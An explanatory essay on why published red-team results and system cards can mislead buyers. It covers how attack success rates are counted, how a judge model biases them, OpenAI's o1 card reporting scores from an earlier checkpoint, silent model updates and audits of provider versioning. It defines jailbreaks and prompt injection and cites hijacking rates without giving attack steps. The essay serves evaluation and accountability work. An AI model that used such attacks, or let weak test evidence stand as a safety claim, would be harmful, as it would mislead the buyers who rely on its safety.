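# When Published Red-Team Results Mislead Buyers About the Safety of Deployed AI Models

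## What red-team results measure and what buyers take from them

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or break its rules in order to find its weaknesses. AI companies do it before they release a model, and often again afterwards, and they publish some of the results. Buyers, from a bank's procurement team to a single subscriber, read those results as evidence about the product they will use. How good that evidence is depends on details that often don't reach them.

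Red teaming is much older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and follows the practice through Cold War simulations to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had red teams attack classified computer systems. Such a red team reports to the people whose defences it attacks, and nobody outside needs to see the findings. When red teams test AI models, buyers may also read the published results.

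Two kinds of attack come up often. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that it answers a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or other material the model reads, causing the model to act against its user's interests.

The attackers include company staff and hired outside experts. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes recruiting people who know law, medicine or laboratory science, and using AI models to generate attacks automatically. Bug-bounty hunters are outsiders who earn money for the flaws they report. Government bodies also test models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, though Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the card.

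### From the test to the buyer

Developers publish a system card, which some call a model card, with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. The Claude Opus 5 card is more than 190 pages long. Near the start, Anthropic states that, unless otherwise stated, every test ran on the final snapshot (the finished, fixed version of the model) with safeguards in place. Readers need that sentence to interpret the later figures, but they will miss it if they open the card at a results table.

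Many buyers will see the results second-hand, in a launch post, a sales slide or a news story. For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports as its main result that attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. Further down, it adds that this result applies only in products such as Claude Cowork, with a mode switched on that adds two layers of protection around the model. Without those layers, the attack success rate was 3.7 percent. The article includes both figures, but a sales slide would probably include only one.

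A White House budget office memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), instructs US federal agencies to request model, system or data cards whenever they buy a language model. Agencies are meant to use these documents to check that models are truthful and politically neutral, but may also use them to compare offers. Vought adds that agencies often buy through resellers and software integrators, and that less information is usually available the further the seller is from the original developer. In those cases, the card describes a model to which another company may have added its own instructions and filters.

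*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) separates the model, which is the trained neural network, from the product, which is an application that uses the model. A system is the product together with its surroundings in operation, including monitoring, engineering staff and users. The paper points out that a safe model can become dangerous once a product connects it to payment services or lets it run code.

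Customers use a deployed system, which consists of the model plus its system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the product), filters, tools, routing and hosting. A model that works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, also has a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act. Any of these parts can change how safe the system is. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, than through the API, the interface on which other companies build products. The claude.ai system prompt contains safety instructions, while the API was tested with no system prompt. A claude.ai subscriber and a software company using the API can therefore get different protection from the same model.

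### Attack success rate

Red-team reports usually give an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attack scenarios, in which the attacker got the forbidden result. The same test can produce different rates depending on whether the report counts attacks or scenarios.

Suppose a tester wants to know how easily a hidden instruction can hijack an email assistant. The tester builds 20 scenarios, each with a planted instruction to forward a confidential invoice to a stranger, and makes ten attempts per scenario, 200 in all. Twelve attempts succeed, across five scenarios. In three other scenarios, the assistant drafts the email but never sends it. The tester repeats the exercise with a filter on, and two attempts succeed, both in the same scenario.

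| Filter | What counts as success | Unit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Email sent | 200 attempts | 6% |
| Off | Email sent | 20 scenarios | 25% |
| Off | Email drafted or sent | 20 scenarios | 40% |
| On | Email sent | 200 attempts | 1% |
| On | Email sent | 20 scenarios | 5% |

All five figures are correct, so the vendor could publish 1 percent and a rival could publish 40 percent without either making an error. A percentage means little unless its publisher states which version of the model was tested, with which safeguards and scaffold, who or what attacked it, how many attempts the attacker had, what counted as success and who judged it.

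Researchers as well as marketers can misread attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89 percent and an older one 31 percent. The new method had, in effect, 392 chances at each request, while the old one had only one, and enough tries can make an unlikely failure nearly certain. They also examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from another study and judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Answering the other nine may be acceptable, yet each answer raises the model's attack success rate.

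The judge, often another AI model, can also distort the reported failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80 percent of the answers from each. If the judge catches 90 percent of the real failures on one system and wrongly flags 30 percent of the harmless answers, the reported rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60 percent. If it catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent on the other system, the reported rate is 46 percent. A buyer would see a 14-point gap between two equally safe systems.

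Buyers can misread a red-team result if they don't notice which unit it counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card gives only the share of prompts that went wrong. Buyers can't use it to calculate the share of responses that went wrong, which is closer to what a user would experience.

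### Finding a flaw and certifying safety

A red team needs only one reproducible example to prove that a model can produce something forbidden, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red-teaming aims only at this kind of "existence proof". A team that finds nothing has proved much less. The model may be safe, or the attackers may have been unskilled or short of time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that identifying no risks does not mean the risks are low, because the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's tools can all change the outcome. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) uses experiments to make the point that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions did not tell anyone to look for.

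For a fixed list of prompts, we can calculate which failure rates a run with no harmful answers rules out. If a model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Kaur applies this formula to a test of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used public benchmark. The chance of a clean run is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.57 percent, or 1 in 174. A clean run therefore rules out higher failure rates with 95 percent confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower ones. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would have a clean run 59 percent of the time.

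For common harms the same arithmetic favours the developer. A model that fails on one prompt in a hundred would survive all 520 only about once in 200 runs, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. It is evidence about prompts like the ones in the test, however. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real traffic. (The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison leaves open how closely the benchmarks match real attacks.)

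When a skilled attacker adapts to each refusal, a hundred probes that build on one another count as one trial, but that trial can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. Safe models are nine times as likely as unsafe ones to withstand it. If the campaign also breaks 85 percent of safe models, the ratio drops to 1.5, and its failure is only weak evidence of safety. To weigh a failed campaign, a developer therefore needs to know how often the method breaks both unsafe and safe models. Trying it on a model known to be weak gives only the rate for unsafe models. Developers routinely build such weak models, but according to Kaur almost none report the result. The rate for safe models is even harder to estimate, because it requires a model that really is acceptably safe.

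### The charge of "security theater"

The main early criticism was *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They examined six public exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming was, what it should cover or what its organisers should disclose. Crowdsourced testers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and sought harms that were easy to produce, while some expert teams worked for six or seven months. Organisers published examples of harmful behaviour in only half the cases. The researchers concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every possible risk came close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them much.

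Feffer and colleagues found that all six exercises turned up problematic behaviour and none led to a decision to withhold the model. This is weaker evidence against red-teaming than it seems, because the cases came from public reports, and a company that shelved a model would have had little reason to publish one. Developers also proposed or made fixes, although Feffer and colleagues often could not tell whether the fixes had worked. They acknowledged that in every case red-teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They objected mainly to what regulators and the public took the exercise to prove.

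Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI concede much of this. Citing the Carnegie Mellon paper, they write that red-teaming is "not a panacea". They warn that models and systems change often once in production, so a finding from one moment may understate a risk or describe a flaw that no longer exists. The work is expensive, and as models improve, testers need more expertise to recognise a dangerous answer. They also want outsiders to specify the thresholds for acceptable risk. Yet they list public trust among the benefits of red-teaming, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of finding flaws, because red-teaming reassures the public when it finds nothing bad.

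### Four ways a true result can mislead

An accurate red-team result can still mislead a buyer about the product. The developer may have tested a different version or setup, the claim may be narrower than it sounds, or the report may omit or play down unfavourable results.

Versions differ because much testing happens before a model is finished. Ahmad and colleagues say that an early snapshot with few or no safeguards will not represent the safety of the model in production. Even a pre-release version with its safeguards in place may not represent it, since the company may not yet be enforcing its policies or detecting abuse. Only the released system can be tested with all of these protections working, and by then customers are using it. Early results can overstate the released model's risk if the tested version lacked protections added later, or understate it if that version lacked the abilities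 that make the final one dangerous. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, therefore includes a question about whether the results came from a version other than the released one.

Changing the test setup can affect red-team results more than changing the model. In a 2026 article for security buyers, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that professional red-teamers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser on 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Anthropic published both figures. The lower one applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and the API does not include those safeguards. If a company builds a browser agent on the API and enters 0.5 percent in its risk review, it is using a figure for a different product.

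Readers can easily mistake a narrow result for a broad one. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. The test did not cover new attacks or browsers, but a hurried reader may think the model resists 96 percent of prompt injections. Readers may also infer too much from the result for Claude Opus 5, which had no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were an independent random sample of real attacks, which nobody has shown, that result would be consistent with a true attack success rate of about 2.3 percent.

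The GPT-5.5 score also shows that buyers can miss a bad result even when it is published. The earlier GPT-5.4-thinking had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, successful attacks rose from 2 in 1,000 to 37 in 1,000. VentureBeat observed that OpenAI did not present the fall as a regression, whereas Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 had done worse than its predecessor in coding tests. Other results are never published, sometimes for good reason. Feffer and colleagues found that testers withheld details for fear of inspiring attackers. A buyer cannot tell from outside whether results were withheld for that reason or because they were embarrassing.

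Buyers can be misled in this way without anyone lying. A lie requires someone to assert what they believe to be false, intending others to believe it. A researcher can write a careful qualification, a marketer can cut it for length, and a salesperson can repeat the shortened version in good faith, but that version still leaves the buyer without the qualification. Some omissions are deliberate and can amount to deception, but showing this requires evidence of intent, which a system card alone will rarely provide.

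## OpenAI's o1: a system card based partly on an earlier version

On 5 December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In the accompanying system card, o1 often scored worse than o1-preview, an early version that customers had been using since September, although they expected the finished model to be better.

Dylan Patel, a technology analyst, took the scores at face value and asked what OpenAI had done to the model. He suspected that the company had cut the model's thinking time or stored its parameters less precisely. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said instead that OpenAI had run some of the tests, including those for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model from before its training had finished), which followed instructions less well. Roon said the released o1 was better than the preview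 "in every meaningful way", and was not sure why OpenAI had failed to communicate this better.

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected these posts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024). He had already drafted a review of the card, assuming it described o1, and had refused to believe some of the results. For example, OpenAI's charts showed almost no improvement over the preview in autonomous work, which did not fit what he knew of the model.

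When another user asked why OpenAI had not tested the current version and revised the card, Roon answered that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more cards. Roon added that the tests were meant more to certify that models were not dangerous than to show off their abilities. That makes the mismatch more serious, because the company may release a model it should have held back if a score for dangerous abilities is too low, whereas a customer whose model has an ordinary benchmark score that is too low gets a better product than expected.

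Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had put o1's name on results from a weaker model, even though those results were supposed to show whether o1 was safe to release. He wrote to the company on 11 December to ask which parts of the card covered o1 and which covered o1 pro, a more expensive mode launched at the same time. Two days later he had received no substantive reply.

### Which version the testers had

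Roon's posts were about the preparedness tests, which OpenAI runs under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating how much each model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Mowshowitz inferred that the results of most of the card's other tests, including those for refusals and jailbreaks, also came from the weaker version, but nothing Roon had written went that far.

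Mowshowitz also made the opposite mistake about a test contributed to the card by METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks by themselves. The results were strong enough that he assumed METR had tested the finished o1, but it had tested an earlier checkpoint, as the card disclosed.

The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes also tested o1 before its release and published their findings separately. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the version they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. It also made mistakes calling tools and formatting its output, so the institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. These differences could skew the results in opposite directions. The institutes warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests. They made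 no claims about other versions of o1.

On 17 December, less than two weeks after the launch, OpenAI replaced the model again. In a developer announcement, OpenAI (2024) introduced a snapshot called o1-2024-12-17 and published updated benchmark scores for it in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science. For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI referred developers back to the system card.

| Tests | What they measured | Version tested |
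|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's preparedness tests | Help with weapons and cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy | Earlier checkpoint |
| METR's test in the system card | Long tasks carried out as an agent | Earlier checkpoint |
| US AISI and UK AISI | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development | Pre-release version without all the final safeguards |
| OpenAI's benchmarks of 17 December | Mathematics, coding, science and other general skills | Released snapshot, o1-2024-12-17 |

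*Higher Reasoning*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes o1 pro as a mode that processes more text while working out each answer, to be more accurate. It came with a $200-a-month subscription. METR did not test o1 pro, and OpenAI did not answer Mowshowitz's question about its own tests.

### When results carry over between versions

OpenAI maintained that the later changes were incremental and that the earlier results still applied. In its December announcement, it called the new snapshot a "new post-trained version" of the model that kept the frontier capabilities described in the card. Post-training is the later stage of training, when developers shape how a model answers and follows instructions. OpenAI defended the practice again in April 2025, after a former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints was bad practice. The Decoder's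 *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

This argument has some merit. A model gets most of its knowledge of virology or software flaws from the long first stage of training, and a few weeks of work on its tone and formatting will probably add little. Retesting also takes time and expert labour, and a company that had to repeat every test after every small change might never finish.

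But this is hard to reconcile with Roon's explanation. If the checkpoint was nearly identical to the released model, why did it score below the preview when the released model scored above it? Both accounts could be true if the checkpoint had the same knowledge as the released model but failed to show it, because it misread instructions or formatted its answers incorrectly. In that case the results do carry over to the released model in a sense, but they were poor measurements of both versions.

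A difference between versions matters more when a score is close to a threshold. OpenAI's o1-preview system card of September 2024, which the blog Planned Obsolescence analysed that October, is a rare example where this can be checked, because it gives results on the same test for both a near-final version and the final one. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about finding errors in laboratory procedures, the near-final model scored 74.5 percent and the final model 81 percent. Human experts who could use Google had scored about 79 percent, so only the released version outscored them.

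On another test in the same card, about planning experiments that copy and combine pieces of DNA, the near-final model scored 39.4 percent and experts 60 percent. A gain of 6.5 points, like the one on ProtocolQA, would have left the model far behind, so this result could survive a modest update. (Neither test settles whether a model is dangerous. Answering multiple-choice questions is easier than coaching a beginner through laboratory work, which was OpenAI's criterion for a high rating.)

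More generally, suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of *T*, and testers measure a score of *s* on a checkpoint. Let *g* be what better prompts and tools would have added to that score, and *d* what later training added. The released model can then reach *s* + *g* + *d*, so the company needs to show that this sum is below *T* to call the model safe. Showing that *s* is below *T* isn't enough, because *g* and *d* could raise the total above it. If *s* is already above *T*, any further improvement leaves the model above it. Alarming results about a model's abilities therefore carry over to a more capable version much better than reassuring ones do.

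Refusals are less predictable, because post-training changes them directly and can make a model stricter or more compliant. A more capable model can also have a higher attack success rate even if its refusals stay the same. In a test on a public jailbreaking site run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI attributed this to o1 giving better answers once someone had got past its defences. The released version of a model may therefore give a useful answer to a jailbreak that produced a useless one in an early version.

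OpenAI has since used a similar rule of thumb for its pro modes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more computation per answer. OpenAI tests the pro mode separately where it thinks the extra computation could change the risk or the safeguards needed. It did so for GPT-5 in biology because that model was already near the threshold for a high rating.

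Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI draws this line in the right place. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) describe accidentally running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost $6,000. The model did notably better than they expected of the standard version, and they found no published safety results for the pro mode to compare with theirs. After readers pointed out OpenAI's earlier explanations, Mahajan and the co-author corrected their claim that nobody had noticed the problem before, but they still wanted the pro modes tested. They also thought it highly unlikely that the newer GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of safeguards such as OpenAI's filters for weapons-related requests.

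### Lower and upper bounds

OpenAI acknowledged in the o1 card that its preparedness results were "a lower bound for potential risks". More prompting, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out behaviour the testers had not seen. Mowshowitz accepted this but replied that someone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound. A model that passes a capability test has at least that much ability, but when it fails, or when a red team finds nothing, the testers may only have asked in the wrong way.

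METR's test of o1 gives an idea of how much the test setup affects a model's measured performance. METR first ran o1 in a general-purpose scaffold and then adapted the scaffold to the model, and performance rose significantly. With the adapted scaffold, o1 did about as well as humans who had two hours for each task. Mowshowitz describes the improvement as going from one hour of human time to two, but he also describes the two-hour result as double that of Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The one-hour figure may therefore be Claude Sonnet's result, not o1's with the general-purpose scaffold.

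Even then, METR estimated that about 70 percent of the remaining failures were probably spurious, meaning that the model had failed for reasons such as using the tools incorrectly. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks and 35 of its 50 failures are of this kind. If better software turned 18 of those 35 into successes, the score would rise from 50 to 68 without any change to the model. We can't add all 35, because METR's category was broad and some of those failures would have been hard to fix. But METR did not regard its result as a good upper bound on the model's capabilities. It had also written of the earlier models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

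The institutes' figures have the same limitation. In US AISI's tests, with ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 percent and the best comparison model solved 35 percent. On a British set of challenges at the level of a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79 percent and the best comparison model solved 90 percent. The institutes had fixed some of the problems with tools before obtaining these scores, and they expected users with more time to find further improvements.

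Testers cannot establish a strict upper bound because nobody can try every prompt and scaffold. They can get closer to one if they have advantages that attackers will lack, such as a version of the model that does not refuse, or permission to train it further on the task. They can also leave a margin below the threshold for whatever they missed. OpenAI wrote that it aimed to test the "worst known case" with methods like these. METR, however, was at a disadvantage because it did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training o1.

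The language of bounds can still confuse readers. In the introduction to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI says it measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but in a later section it calls the results a lower bound. These statements can both be true if the upper bound applies to the settings OpenAI offers and the lower bound, which is the relevant one for judging safety, applies to everything a determined user might try.

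### What the name "o1" covered

OpenAI had used the name "o1" loosely from the start. Planned Obsolescence noted in October 2024 that the company's website seemed to apply the o1-preview scorecard to "o1", which was not yet on sale. OpenAI had written in the card that its evaluations pertained to "the full family of o1 models". In December, OpenAI labelled the checkpoint's scores "o1", which was also the product's name. The two safety institutes also used "o1" as shorthand for the version they had tested. They explained this on the first page of their report, but on the next page they described that version as one released on 5 December.

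From 17 December, developers could request o1-2024-12-17 by its dated name. That name identified the model they were using, but not the one that had received the preparedness scores. OpenAI planned to move ChatGPT users to the new version and keep calling it o1. (In the August 2026 card, OpenAI uses the month of release to distinguish two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that were in use at the same time.) A careful buyer in December 2024 might have checked the name on the system card against the name on the product and found that they matched.

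## Can a published test be tied to the model now being served?

A dated name such as o1-2024-12-17 identifies a single snapshot of a model. Many customers instead call an alias, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot at any time. Aliases save developers from editing their software at every release, and the newer snapshot is usually better. But after a switch, anyone who tested the old snapshot has results for a model they no longer use.

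The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. A bank that red-teamed deepseek-chat in the first month it was offered and never changed its code would have ended up using a model several versions newer than the one it tested. The bank could have learned when to test again by reading DeepSeek's release notes, which listed the upgrades.

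A silent update gives customers no such chance. It is a change that alters a deployed system's behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The provider may have retrained or compressed the model, rewritten the system prompt, adjusted a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests or answers), or started sending some requests to a different model. The model name customers use in their requests can stay the same.

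Auditors would fix this with a chain of custody. In a criminal case, police record everyone who handles a blood sample so that the court knows the laboratory tested the right one. For an AI model, a chain of custody would let outsiders trace a published test result to the system now being served.

### Scoring nine providers

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard for nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the traceability of safety tests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23.

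Their chain of custody connects the identifier the API returns, the snapshot the developer tested for its safety report, and the content policy that applied to that snapshot. It includes the policy because the policy determines what counts as a failure. If a company loosens its rules on political persuasion, for example, answers that used to count as successful attacks no longer do, so the attack success rate falls even though the model hasn't changed.

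| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety results | 7 |
| Documents an identifier that will not silently change | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the tested snapshot in the safety report | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the tested snapshot is the one served | 0 |
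| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models. Seven publish figures, and six others repeat substantial safety tests at major releases. Chatbot subscribers know even less than developers who use the API, because none of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses.

A company's total score is a poor guide to whether its published tests can be tied to the model it now serves. OpenAI earned the most points, helped by good practice elsewhere on the scorecard, but only Anthropic, which came third, got credit for naming the snapshot it had tested.

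OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for families of models. Developers can call a specific snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not state which snapshot earned the scores. It may have been the launch-day snapshot, but readers can't assume so, because the preparedness results in OpenAI's o1 card did not come from the version of o1 released at launch.

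Anthropic states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit, because some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest score is the cautious choice for that kind of test, but it means a reader can't treat every number in the card as a measurement of the product.

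Even a fixed name can be hard to recognise as fixed. Since its 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used permanent identifiers that contain no date and so look like aliases. Abraham and Bucknall list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in one passage but treat that generation's names as fixed in another.

### How much the zero means

The paper finds that no provider lets an outsider confirm that the tested model is the one being served. How serious this is depends on what counts as confirmation, and the paper uses two standards. One is its definition, which requires only that an outsider can use public information to match an API response to the right safety report. A developer who calls Opus 4.7 can find the Opus 4.7 card and read that Anthropic tested the final snapshot, which seems to come close to meeting that standard.

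However, Abraham and Bucknall's explanation of the zero asks for proof that the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the system prompt and the classifiers now running match the ones tested, and nobody offers that proof. The model name in an API response is the provider's assertion. It is still some evidence, because a provider that returned a false name would be making a false statement to every customer who relied on it.

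One person scored the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The co-author did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. Both used only public documents and ordinary API access, and Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of the study. Before finalizing a zero for all nine companies, they searched archived pages and technical references for counterexamples. A zero therefore means that an outsider can't see the link, though the company may have a good one in its internal records.

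The paper also has less evidence of silent updates than its title suggests. DeepSeek documented its changes, and Google and Anthropic both warn developers that the model behind an alias can change. None of the examples is of a company altering a pinned snapshot without telling anyone, and Abraham and Bucknall would have had trouble detecting such a change with the methods they used.

A second audit reached the same overall result. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reviewed the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies. It checked for a versioned name for the tested model, an identifier for the served version in the API, and a clear account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows the earlier safety claims. None of the 13 had all three.

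The last requirement replaces Abraham and Bucknall's link to the content policy and is probably more useful to a buyer, who wants to know when a result expires. The two samples are likely to overlap because there are few large providers, so their agreement is mostly a check on how each team read the documents.

### One model, several hosts

Many companies get their models from a host, a business that runs other developers' models on its own servers. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosts: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Six met three of the four criteria, so the scores barely distinguish them, though the hosts do differ in what they serve.

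Azure turns on a content filter by default for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's own API lacks that filter. An attack that succeeds on one service may fail on the other, although customers of both would tell their auditors that they use GPT-5. Azure's filter probably makes the system safer but also causes more refusals.

Hosts can also quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run and can change its answers. Together AI discloses that it serves gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, in a compact format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the precision of each model. Abraham and Bucknall did not measure whether precision affected safety, so the example shows only a gap in disclosure.

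Developers and cloud platforms may also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere withdrew one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock was due to keep serving it for another eleven months. A buyer who relied on the developer's website could conclude that a model was out of service while the buyer's own customers were still using it.

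A dated identifier isn't always enough to tie a published test to the model now being served. *The name is not the model*, a LessWrong post, compared two routes to a Google model, both pinned to names that reported the same version, gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219. In about one refusal in ten on one route, the model cited a numbered rule that did not appear in its logged system prompt. It never did so on the other route. The writer could not tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden layer of the service added it.

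Outsiders who publish safety comparisons can run into the same difficulty. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested a beta version of o3-mini that OpenAI had not yet released, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that the researchers ran on their own machines because the larger ones did not fit. Both choices were reasonable, and the paper describes them. But a reader who saw only the title would think of the products that OpenAI and DeepSeek were selling, and the paper tested neither.

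### What outsiders can detect

The ICML researchers also probed live services. They examined answers that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which a test that counts only refusals would misread. They found differences between endpoints (the addresses at which a service takes requests) that offered DeepSeek V3, and found that a single deployment behaved differently in different languages. They also repeated requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness, and the behaviour still varied.

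These results establish that behaviour varies, but they provide little evidence of why. The DeepSeek V3 endpoints may have differed in their filters, system prompts or numerical precision. The differences between languages could arise without a model update, because a model can have had less safety training in some languages. During the 30 days, the provider may have changed the model or a filter, or moved the traffic to other hardware. The researchers concluded that they could not cleanly attribute any of the variation to a cause, because no public record tied the services to a tested version.

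Providers often put the current date in the system prompt, where it changes automatically and can affect whether a model refuses a request. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) varied that date and recorded whether models refused or answered the same prompts. Among prompts that got a final answer on both dates, the outcome changed in an average of 1.5 percent of cases for gpt-oss and 7.1 percent for SmolLM3, a small open model. The dates ranged from 2024 to 2026, so the difference between two consecutive days might be smaller. Still, someone monitoring a chatbot for a month could mistake the effect of the changing date for a model update.

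Detecting that a served model has changed is getting cheap. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some APIs report these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token of output, repeat the request and test whether the average log probability has changed. They developed the method because earlier ones cost too much to run regularly on the many models available, so most updates went unmonitored.

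*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that needs only the model's ordinary output. It sends a fixed set of prompts at intervals and compares the distribution of answers with that of the previous round. The paper lists new weights, quantization, caching, routing and hardware among the possible causes of a difference. A customer who gets an alarm learns that one of these may have changed, but not whether the model has become easier to jailbreak.

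To find that out, the customer has to repeat the safety tests, which are much less sensitive. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of one kind of prompt, and an update triples the rate to 3 percent. The customer runs 200 prompts and raises an alarm at six or more failures. Without the update, the chance of a false alarm is only about 1.6 percent. With it, the chance of an alarm is 56 percent, so the customer would miss the change almost half the time. Larger tests detect such changes more reliably, but they cost more, and somebody has to judge all the answers.

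Neither method can link the served model to the developer's own red-team test. A fingerprint taken in March shows only whether the model has changed since March. If the developer tested a different snapshot in January, the fingerprint can still match from March onwards without revealing the mismatch. Developers could fix this by publishing a fingerprint of the tested snapshot with the results, but this would work only as long as nobody tuned later versions to reproduce that fingerprint.

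### Contracts that restrict testing

Customers may also lack permission to check. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere does so explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, and these could cover benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

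The count of six treats both kinds of clause alike, which is debatable. A hospital checking whether its own chatbot resists jailbreaks is not building a rival to OpenAI, and OpenAI seems unlikely to sue it. A competitor or a commercial testing firm faces more risk. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause of this type, and press reports at the time gave benchmarking as one of the concerns. Many researchers publish tests of these services anyway, but providers can still choose whom to enforce the clauses against. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith testing.

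### Content hashes

Replicate labels every deployment with a content hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different string. Old versions remain available under their own hashes, so an auditor could publish an attack success rate with the hash, and a customer could request that exact version a year later. Abraham and Bucknall found no system as strong at any other provider or host, and they take Replicate's as proof that companies can offer permanent versions in production.

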